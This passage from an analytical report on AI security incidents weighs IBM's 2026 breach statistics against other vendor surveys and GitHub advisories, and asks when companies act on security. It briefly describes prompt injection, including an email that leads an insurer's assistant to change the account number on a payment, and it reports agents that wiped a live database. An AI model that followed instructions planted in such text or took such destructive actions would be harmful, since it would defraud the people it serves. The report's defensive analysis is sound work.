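The eightfold difference may not be real, because the two questions may not match. One question is about having access controls, and the other is about having *proper* ones. A company that had controls and was breached anyway may well decide afterwards that they weren't proper. It would then belong in the bottom row, but this calculation puts it in the top one. If that happened at 40 of the 116 organisations, the share with an incident would be 21% in both rows.

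Even a real difference wouldn't prove that the controls prevented incidents. Companies that control access to their AI probably also update their software faster and watch their logs more closely. The study could also miss a benefit, because it would exclude a company whose controls prevented its only breach.

The Drift theft is a better reason to install access controls than the 92% figure. It also showed that controls on staff logins don't cover non-human identities. Only 46% of organisations secure these identities in their AI work, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

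### What the 43% is a share of

IBM's most quoted figure on shadow AI is 43%, up from 20% in 2025, but sources differ on what it is a percentage of. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes it as a share of security incidents, Forkast as a share of all security breaches, and ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) as a share of the sample.

ComplexDiscovery is probably right. In the 2025 edition, the chart behind the 20% reports answers to the question "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" Of the organisations asked, 20% said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure. In the text beside the chart, however, IBM describes the 20% as a share of breaches, which may have started the confusion.

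If Ponemon repeated the question in 2026, about 259 of the 602 organisations (43%) had at least one incident involving unapproved AI tools. This doesn't show that those tools caused 43% of the breaches, because an organisation's incident and its breach could be separate events. For example, a clerk might have pasted customers' letters into a free chatbot in spring, and a thief might have used a stolen password at the same company in autumn.

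Cost figures also support this reading. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, reports average costs of $5.33 million for incidents that involved AI and $4.70 million for the rest. For the overall average to be $4.99 million, about 46% of breaches must have involved AI. That group is much larger than the 21% with attacks on AI systems, and it probably includes shadow AI.

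The doubling is less certain than it looks. The 2025 figure would have been 31% if every organisation that was unsure had actually had an incident. Companies that have started looking for shadow AI will also find more of it. Only 49% of these incidents led to lost or compromised data, so that happened to about a fifth of the sample.

### The fall in governance controls

IBM's study covered six AI governance measures in both its 2025 and 2026 editions, and five became less common. In the 2025 edition, IBM counted them only among organisations with an AI policy, which made up 37% of the sample. In 2026, 32% had a policy. The last two columns show each measure as a share of all organisations, assuming IBM counted the same way in 2026.

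| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | 2025, all organisations | 2026, all organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deployment | 45% | 38% | 17% | 12% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% | 14% | 11% |
| AI governance framework | 39% | 33% | 14% | 11% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% | 13% | 10% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% | 8% | 8% |

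Security Management treats the 38% that required strict approval as a share of all organisations. *Shadow AI Data Breach Cost 2026* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026) treats it as a share of only those enforcing AI governance, which is closer to the 2025 method. On that basis, only about one in eight of all organisations required strict approval. Adversarial testing was the only measure that appeared to grow, but it did not become more common across the whole sample.

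The declines are weak evidence that companies are becoming careless. About 220 organisations had a policy in 2025 and 190 in 2026, so a seven-point fall could be due to chance even if the samples were random. The share with no policy at all also fell, from 41% to 35%, while the share still writing one rose from 22% to 33%, so many companies seem to have started a policy but not finished it.

### Plans to spend after a breach

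In the main study, 64% of organisations planned to spend more on security after their breach, up from 49% in the previous edition. More than half planned to buy tools for securing and governing AI, an increase of 88%, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). In Britain, 61% planned to spend more on security, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026).

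Ponemon surveyed the same organisations again in May 2026, and 456 responded. Of these, 356 had heard that the latest AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and 85% of that group planned to spend more as a result. IBM compares this 85% with the 64% and takes the difference as a sign that organisations are starting to act on future risks instead of waiting for an incident.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because all of these organisations had already had an incident. The 85% also leaves out 100 organisations that answered but hadn't heard the news. If none of those 100 planned to spend more, the share of all 456 would be 66%, almost the same as after the breach. The survey also recorded only plans, which a company can drop when its next budget is tight.

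### Why other surveys give higher figures

Other surveys give much higher figures than IBM's 21%. eWeek's *AI Governance Gap Widens as Enterprises Report Security Incidents* (2026) covers surveys by DigiCert and the research firm Gartner. TechInformed covers Proofpoint's results and those of Check Point and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

| Survey | Result | What counted | Commercial interest |
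|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 21% | A breach that targeted an AI model or application | IBM sells security software |
| Gartner | 32% | An attack that used hostile prompts | Gartner sells research and advice |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 47% | A security incident involving an AI agent in the past year | Zenity, which sells agent security, commissioned it |
| Proofpoint | 50% | A suspicious or confirmed AI incident | Proofpoint sells email and data security |
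| Check Point | 54% | A confirmed AI-related incident of any kind | Check Point sells network and cloud security |
| DigiCert | 78% | An AI incident or the discovery of an AI vulnerability | DigiCert sells digital certificates |

Most of the spread probably comes from the wording. If the insurer's team found in a test that an email could change the account number on a dummy payment, and fixed the flaw the same day, DigiCert would count the insurer but IBM would not. A company that tests its assistant carefully is therefore more likely to be in DigiCert's 78% than one that doesn't test it.

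Check Point's figure includes events that have little to do with attacks on a company's AI. Unapproved use of AI was the most common, at 41%, and 37% reported attackers' use of AI-generated content such as deepfakes. A company with no AI of its own could therefore have reported an incident. Another 24% of respondents suspected an incident but lacked the data to confirm it.

Proofpoint's 50% applies only to organisations that already had AI security controls, which were 63% of those surveyed. Without the matching figure for organisations that had no controls, it doesn't show whether controls work, and neither does IBM's 92%. Controls help a company notice incidents, and some companies install them because of an earlier incident, both of which can raise the reported rate among companies that have them. Proofpoint's sample also leaned towards senior staff at large firms, which tend to have more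 AI systems to attack.

IBM's figure is the lowest even though IBM studied only organisations that had been breached, which should have raised it, so the choice of organisations can't explain the low figure. Commercial interest can't fully explain the differences between the figures either, since IBM also sells security products. But a sponsor chooses the question, and asking about "incidents or vulnerabilities" produces a higher headline figure than asking about "breaches".

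### What software advisories record

Software advisories avoid some of these problems because they are public notices of specific flaws. Each one names a software package, the affected versions and the type of weakness. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mentioned language models or related software.

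The advisories used 99 labels from a standard list of weakness types, and the researchers found no weakness type specific to language models. The most common label was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of stored objects, with 22 each. Unsafe loading is also what makes pickle model files dangerous. Programmers knew about these mistakes long before chatbots existed. About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when the researchers collected the data, so updating the software would not have removed them.

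Two of the researchers then read 100 of the advisories and sorted them into OWASP's categories of AI risk. They put 44 under supply chain, 20 under excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) and 18 under prompt injection. Some 37 belonged in more than one category. In some cases, an attacker's text influenced the model, which then passed a value to a tool that ran it as a command. The official label for such a flaw might just be "command injection", which omits the model's part in the attack.

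People who file advisories choose from existing labels, so this method is poorly suited to discovering new kinds of weakness. It also misses cases like the GitHub demonstration, where a model follows instructions in hostile text while all the surrounding software works as designed, because there is no faulty code to repair and no safe version to recommend. Flaws in hosted products such as Copilot are missing too, because customers don't install those products as packages.

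The 99 types are good evidence that AI software contains many ordinary mistakes. They are very weak evidence that it contains nothing else.

### A new problem or neglected basics?

Many commentators conclude from IBM's figures that AI security problems result mostly from neglected basics. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes the risk to identity, API and cloud problems that companies have had for years. eWeek argues that companies "do not need a separate AI security universe" and should add AI to their existing programmes. IBM largely agrees, but its researchers, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, add that "behavioral attacks" undermine how models reason and respond, whereas traditional attacks compromise systems.

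The two most common incident types in 2026 were both ordinary ones. This is the strongest evidence that organisations neglect the basics, but the ranking depends partly on how IBM divides the categories. In 2025 it put compromised applications, APIs and plug-ins into one category, which came first at 30%. It split attacks on the model into four categories, which add up to 77%. Some organisations chose several, so the share that reported any attack on a model is between 24% and 77%. If IBM had counted these attacks as one category, it might have come first.

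IBM also says that open-source models and models bought from suppliers had similar incident rates, and suggests that how companies manage their AI matters more than where they get it. The 2025 edition gives only shares of incidents, 26% for open-source models and 29% for AI that suppliers host. These shares would indicate similar risk only if similar numbers of companies used each type.

Ordinary failures are easier to recognise than prompt injections. An investigator can find the setting that exposed a cloud folder even months later. Prompt injections may leave no such trace, so any count of known incidents will probably include too few of them.

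It helps to ask whether each incident would still have happened if an ordinary program had held the same access. The Drift theft would have, but a sentence in an email would not have got the false bank account for Harrow Plumbing into an ordinary payment program.

By this test, most of the damage that outsiders can verify so far, including the Drift and LiteLLM thefts, came from neglecting basic security. But those who see a new problem are right that a company could do all the basics well and still have an assistant that follows a stranger's instructions.

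## Why organisations act only after an incident

Anyscale added a login to Ray after two criminal campaigns had taken over open clusters. BerriAI tightened LiteLLM's release process after the theft in March, and after EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly let customers keep outside email out of Copilot's answers. Okta, by contrast, had limited which internet addresses could use its Salesforce connection before anyone tried a stolen Drift token there.

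Such cases can't show how common early action is, because its successes are hard to see. In his testimony to a US congressional committee, *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, Gordon (2007) points out that nobody observes a loss that security has prevented. Directors can see what a breach cost, but a company with good security may have little to show them for the money it spent.

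### Early checks and late controls

Much of the evidence that companies act late comes from companies that sell security. IBM found that 64% of breached organisations planned to spend more on security, but this doesn't show how many other organisations had already spent the money. In *Healthcare cybersecurity must be proactive not reactive, expert says*, Davis reports a survey in which two-thirds of businesses waited for an attack before they engaged a security vendor. Raytheon Foreground Security, which sold such services, commissioned the survey. The survey also predates today's AI assistants, and a company with a capable security team may not need a vendor.

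In a SANS Institute survey, 95% of security leaders said they believe that attackers already use AI, but only 16% had shifted to defending against such attacks, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. These figures concern criminals' use of AI, and a company that is slow to defend against it may still check its own AI assistants carefully.

The best evidence of action before an incident comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). In that survey, 64% of respondents had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% who review their tools periodically and 24% who check them only once.

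AB magazine's *companies strengthen cyber defences* reports a sample of 804 people in 92 countries, including executives, academics and members of civil society. If both years' samples were random and of that size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than five points. The samples probably weren't random, but that is unlikely to account for all of a 27-point rise. The wording is a bigger problem, because the World Economic Forum asked only whether a process exists, and a form that a manager signs without reading would count.

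Other figures suggest that many companies stop after this first step. In the Check Point survey that TechInformed covers, 56% either had no formal security testing for their generative AI applications or tested them only occasionally. Only 17% had widely installed controls that work while an application runs, such as limits on which tools it may use. These results are compatible with the 64%, because a company can question a supplier before buying a tool but never test the finished system by attacking it. Organisations now often seem to ask about security early but put off the expensive testing and runtime controls.

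### When waiting makes sense

Delaying security work is sometimes reasonable. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn argued in 2003 that a company can treat a security purchase as an option, which it may use now or later. Gordon testified that a company should often defer some security spending until it knows more, because the benefits are so hard to estimate.

A company that bought a prompt-injection filter in 2024 might now wish it had waited, because the attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed that it may have paid for weaker protection than the figures in the vendor's sales material indicated.

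An example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a company planning for the next two years is considering a control that costs $100,000. There is a 30% chance that the threat it prevents is real, and a real threat would cost the company $120,000 a year.

If the organisation acts now, it pays $100,000 for a security control whether or not the threat is real. If it never acts, it has a 30% chance of losing $240,000, an expected cost of $72,000. If it waits a year, it has a 30% chance of losing $120,000, learning that the threat is real and then paying $100,000 for the control. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 30% of $220,000, or $66,000, which makes it the cheapest choice.

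| Choice | Expected cost if a real threat costs $120,000 a year | Expected cost if it costs $400,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Never act | $72,000 | $240,000 |
| Wait a year, then act if the threat is real | $66,000 | $150,000 |

If the yearly loss is $400,000, acting now costs least. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting costs least when the yearly loss is between $100,000 and about $233,000. Below $100,000, the control costs more than the second-year loss it would prevent, so the company should never buy it.

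The example assumes that the company notices a real threat within the year. A company that doesn't notice incidents learns nothing by waiting, so it bears the cost of never acting. If the yearly loss is $200,000, waiting costs $90,000 for a company that notices every real threat and $120,000 for one that notices none, compared with $100,000 for acting now. Waiting is worthwhile in this case only if the company would notice a real threat at least two times in three. A company with poor logs should therefore buy some controls that a company with good logs can postpone.

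The example also treats the loss as a steady yearly amount. An average of $120,000 could instead come from a 1% yearly chance of losing $12 million. A year without a loss would then provide almost no evidence about the risk, and the company might not survive a $12 million loss. Gordon notes that reducing how much losses vary is valuable in itself, a benefit that a calculation based on averages leaves out.

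### Letting attackers reveal the weakest point

A company usually faces many threats and doesn't know which one an attacker will choose. Böhme and Moore (2010) model this problem with a defender who protects an asset worth $1 million against 25 possible attacks and decides in each round which ones to block. The attacker uses the cheapest unblocked attack, as long as it is profitable. The attacker knows the cost of each attack, but the defender can only estimate it.

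The model compares a defender who must choose all defences at the start with one who can add more after seeing an attack succeed.

| Defender's uncertainty | Defences if there is only one chance to choose | Rounds with an attack | Defences at the start if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
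| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

Some breaches may be a side effect of a sensible security strategy. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can add defences later starts with fewer and suffers more attacks than one who must choose them all at once. But the return on security spending is 52.8% for the first defender and 31.2% for the second, because less of the first defender's money goes on preventing attacks that nobody would have tried. With high uncertainty, a defender who must choose all defences at once doesn't know what to protect and gives up.

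When British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, they correctly expected less fraud in shops. They did not foresee how quickly criminals would move to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card. Many banks then gave customers card readers that check the PIN for online payments too.

The model fits some AI weaknesses better than others. Each successful attack costs $25,000, or 2.5% of the asset, so the defender can always recover and try again. An insurer whose whole claims archive has been stolen can't recover in the same way. The defender in the model also sees which attack worked, while a thief who changes an account number through a polite email may leave no sign of how it happened. Böhme and Moore note that they count only the defender's costs, not the public's.

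A company can also learn from attacks on others, but only if somebody publishes the details. EchoLeak has no known victims, yet developers learned from it to check which websites an AI assistant's answers can load images from. Gordon describes a free-rider problem in groups that share security information, where each member reveals little and hopes to learn a lot from the rest. If every company waits for others to be attacked and the victims don't share what happened, companies will learn little from each other.

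### Costs that fall on other people

A company may also delay because someone else will pay for the breach. Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that poor security often results from poor incentives. Similarly, Gordon argues that a company that invests in security pays the full cost, while other users of the network get part of the benefit.

Suppose customers bear $300,000 of the $400,000 yearly loss in the example, leaving the company with $100,000 a year. Acting now still costs the company $100,000, while waiting and never acting each have an expected cost of $60,000. The company has no financial reason to act, even though acting now would cost it and its customers the least in total.

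AI incidents have harmed people and businesses outside the breached company. After the Drift theft, Salesloft's customers had to replace their own credentials, and the breach at Mercor may have exposed job applicants' passports. These cases fit Anderson's explanation, but they don't show that Salesloft or Mercor spent too little on security *because* others would suffer. Showing that would require evidence of what the companies knew and how they decided what to spend.

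### Near misses and shortcuts

The calculations so far assume that managers interpret their experience correctly. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in 2008 that people tend to take a near miss as a sign of safety. At the insurer, a clerk might notice by luck that a payment has the wrong account number. A manager could reasonably conclude that the insurer nearly lost money, but might instead record that the approval step worked.

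If tests with dummy payments show that clerks miss 30% of altered account numbers, seven catches in a year would suggest that about three thefts succeeded. The manager should respond to those catches by looking for the thefts that the clerks missed.

A year without incidents is also easy to misread. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a threat is real, and a 50% chance that the company would notice a real threat within a year. If it notices nothing that year, the chance that the threat is real falls to about 18%. If the company had only a 10% chance of noticing, the figure would fall only to about 28%, and the company would have learned almost nothing from the quiet year. Many companies can't tell which case applies to them.

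Decisions based on past incidents can make this worse. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* simulates companies that invest in handling incidents only when the number, severity or cost of incidents reaches a set level. In the simulation, managers get caught in a loop that keeps them unaware of the risk. Plausibly, a company with few people looking for incidents finds few, and then sees no reason to hire more. The simulation shows that such a loop is possible, but not how many companies are in one.

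The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organisation comes to accept departures from its own rules as normal. The term is closely associated with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had data on seals that eroded in cold weather, but earlier flights had succeeded, and people repeatedly explained the warnings away.

Johann Rehberger applies the idea to AI in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies let models' unreliable output trigger important actions, find that it usually goes well, and then reduce human oversight. Each "temporary" shortcut becomes the new standard, until the organisation forgets why it had the safeguard. Willison (2025), who recommends the essay, asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

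As evidence, Rehberger points out that suppliers now sell agents while warning customers that they might compromise their computers, and that agents have already wiped a live database and formatted hard drives. These examples show that companies accept a known risk, but not that they drift into it gradually, as he describes. Demonstrating that would require records of the same company's safeguards over several years.

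The insurer can collect such records about itself. Whenever someone relaxes a rule, such as by allowing the assistant to release payments during a storm, the team can note the reason and an expiry date in a register. If nine of the 12 temporary exceptions in the register are past their expiry dates, the drift has begun. Someone has to maintain the register, and some managers will be irritated at having to ask for the same exception again.

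### Unclear ownership and pressure to launch

Even a manager who reads the evidence correctly may not be the one who can act on it. In Check Point's survey, 44% of respondents named the security team or its head as primarily accountable for AI security risk, 40% named a committee from several departments and 36% named the head of IT. These figures total 120%, so some respondents evidently named more than one. In IBM's study, according to Emerging Europe, only 19% of organisations reported that the people who govern AI coordinate with those responsible for security.

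Staff and leaders may disagree about whether anyone manages the risk. In the SANS survey, 50% of leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, compared with 36% of staff. The survey included only 57 leaders, who may have worked for different organisations from the other respondents, so the true gap could be small.

These figures are good evidence that ownership is unclear at many companies, but weaker evidence that this causes delay, because none of the surveys examined whether companies with one owner fixed known weaknesses faster than companies with several.

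Suppose an insurer's claims assistant will save £30,000 a month in clerks' time, and proper testing would take two months. The claims director sees a definite loss of £60,000 from the delay. The security team can offer only an uncertain estimate of the losses from a theft that may never happen, and those losses might not come out of the claims director's budget.

According to Gordon, most executives would rather raise profits by increasing revenue than by cutting costs, partly because the stock market rewards growth. Security spending prevents losses, so it is at a disadvantage against a new product when the two compete for funding. Rehberger gives competition between companies and the wish to be first as further reasons. The World Economic Forum finds that companies often rush to adopt AI features faster than they secure them.

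Check Point's survey provides some support. It found that 70% of organisations had generative AI in live use, but only 26% said their security architecture was ready for AI or needed only minor changes, so many must have launched before they considered themselves ready. Pressure isn't the only possible reason, though, because a company might sensibly launch a harmless assistant first and improve the architecture before adding payment features.

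The insurer could give the decision to one person, who sets the launch date and whose budget pays for both the controls and any losses. That person would have to weigh the £60,000 against the theft. However, someone personally responsible for losses may refuse useful projects. The directors can reduce this problem by stating in advance how much loss they will accept.

### Hospitals that spent early

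The best data on whether early spending works comes from American hospitals and predates modern AI systems. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compares what hospitals spent before a breach with what they spent in response to one. The study covers 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. It used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor changes the rate of breaches.

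When the researchers measured spending in dollars, each extra unit of early spending was associated with a breach rate about 4% lower, while spending after a breach was associated with almost no difference. Organisations that spent early also had smaller breaches and paid less to notify patients, which contradicts the claim that early spending is usually wasted on the wrong threats.

In Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson argues that an organisation also learns by looking for its own weaknesses. He is replying to those who favour waiting because early spending requires a large sum at the start and may go on dangers that aren't real. If he is right, the model by Böhme and Moore understates the value of early action, because its defender learns only from successful attacks.

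The result has limits even for hospitals. A hospital that spends early may also have better managers and more careful staff. Kwon and Johnson corrected statistically for the fact that hospitals choose when to spend, but this can't remove every such difference. In a later study of American healthcare, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) also point out that some organisations adopt security measures mostly for show, which affects how much they benefit. AI policies have the same problem. In Check Point's survey, 45% of organisations had a written AI security policy, but only 14% actively enforced and audited theirs.

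Applying the result to AI requires more caution. The hospitals bought antivirus software, firewalls, encryption, intrusion detection, spam filters and login systems, most of which were mature products by 2005. Encryption and logins also protect AI deployments, so the study supports buying those early. It provides little evidence about prompt-injection detectors, which have no comparable record.

### Insurance, contracts and postponed laws

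Outsiders can give a company a reason to act before an incident by making it pay for more of the harm it causes, or by refusing to do business with it until it improves.

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to act before an incident. An insurance company also buys cover for its own operations, and if that cover paid three-quarters of a $400,000 loss, the company would bear only $100,000. It would then have no financial reason to act now, just as when the costs fall on customers. The provider of that cover can restore the incentive by charging less for good controls or by excluding AI losses.

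Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Such an exclusion leaves the insured company to bear the loss, but it can prompt early action only if someone at the company reads it. It may have little effect on cyber theft, which general liability policies often don't cover. It is not yet known whether the clauses have led any company to add controls.

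Contracts often limit what a supplier has to pay after a failure, commonly to a year's fees. If an AI supplier charges $60,000 a year and a flaw costs its customer $400,000, the supplier would pay at most $60,000 under that limit. A large customer can demand a higher limit, but a smaller one will probably do better by asking for evidence of testing before it signs, because the supplier could still lose the sale.

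Laws can force companies to act before an incident, but only if the deadline is credible. The EU AI Act's main duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending regulation took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The European Commission argued for the delay on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. That is a fair reason, but the delay rewarded companies that had done nothing. A company that had spent $100,000 on compliance by July had paid at least 16 months earlier than necessary, while a competitor that waited still had its money. Managers may reasonably expect the next deadline to move as well.

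Organisations still face some pressure despite the postponement. Since August 2026, providers have had to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system. Emerging Europe points out that a company that can't list its AI systems in 2026 won't be able to document that they comply in 2027. A tool that ranks job applicants for the insurer's personnel department would be high-risk, so the team should at least find out who uses one.

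Legal pressure may also lead companies to buy less useful protection. In the hospital study, each unit of early spending was associated with a 4% lower breach rate, but only about 1% lower where legal pressure applied. Temple University suggests that a hospital under a mandate may aim to satisfy the rule without analysing its own threats. The same model also links legal pressure to far fewer breaches, so the study isn't an argument against such laws.

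### What has persuaded organisations to act early

Sarbanes-Oxley, a 2002 American law, is one rule that seems to have worked. It requires listed companies to have sound internal controls over their financial reporting, which now depends on computers. Gordon cites research that found more security activity after the law passed, and concludes that the law gave companies a strong incentive to spend on security. He acknowledges that nobody had directly tested its effect on spending.

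Sales may be a stronger motive than fear of a breach. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a trustworthy AI laboratory at Stanford, told Help Net Security that early adopters of detailed technical standards for AI security report faster procurement, clearer preparation for audits and fewer obstacles when deploying agents in regulated industries. Organisations get these benefits even if nobody attacks them, so a manager doesn't have to prove that a theft was prevented. The benefits are self-reported, and Koyejo co-founded Virtue AI, which sells AI security. He also says that no large long-term study has yet compared adopters' incident rates with those of other organisations.

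Changing worries about generative AI may have contributed to the rise in checks that the World Economic Forum found. In 2025, 47% of its respondents named attackers' growing abilities as their main concern about the technology, and 22% named data leaks. A year later, data leaks led with 34%, and attackers' abilities had fallen to 29%. A company that worries about its own assistant leaking data has a reason to check it before launch. However, the survey didn't cover companies' reasons for checking, so it can't confirm this explanation.

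Testing can also help persuade directors, because it can provide some of the information a company would otherwise get from an attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the weakest-link model to include security work during development. In the extended model, this work reduces the defender's uncertainty about vulnerabilities and makes attacks more expensive.

In the two-year example with a loss of $120,000 a year, acting now is the cheapest choice if the threat is more than about 45% likely to be real. The insurer's directors might start at 30%, having read about prompt injection but never seen it. If they then watch a tester change the account number on a dummy payment by sending one email to a copy of their own assistant, they might reasonably raise that estimate to 60%. Acting now would still cost $100,000, compared with an expected $132,000 for waiting and $144,000 for never acting.
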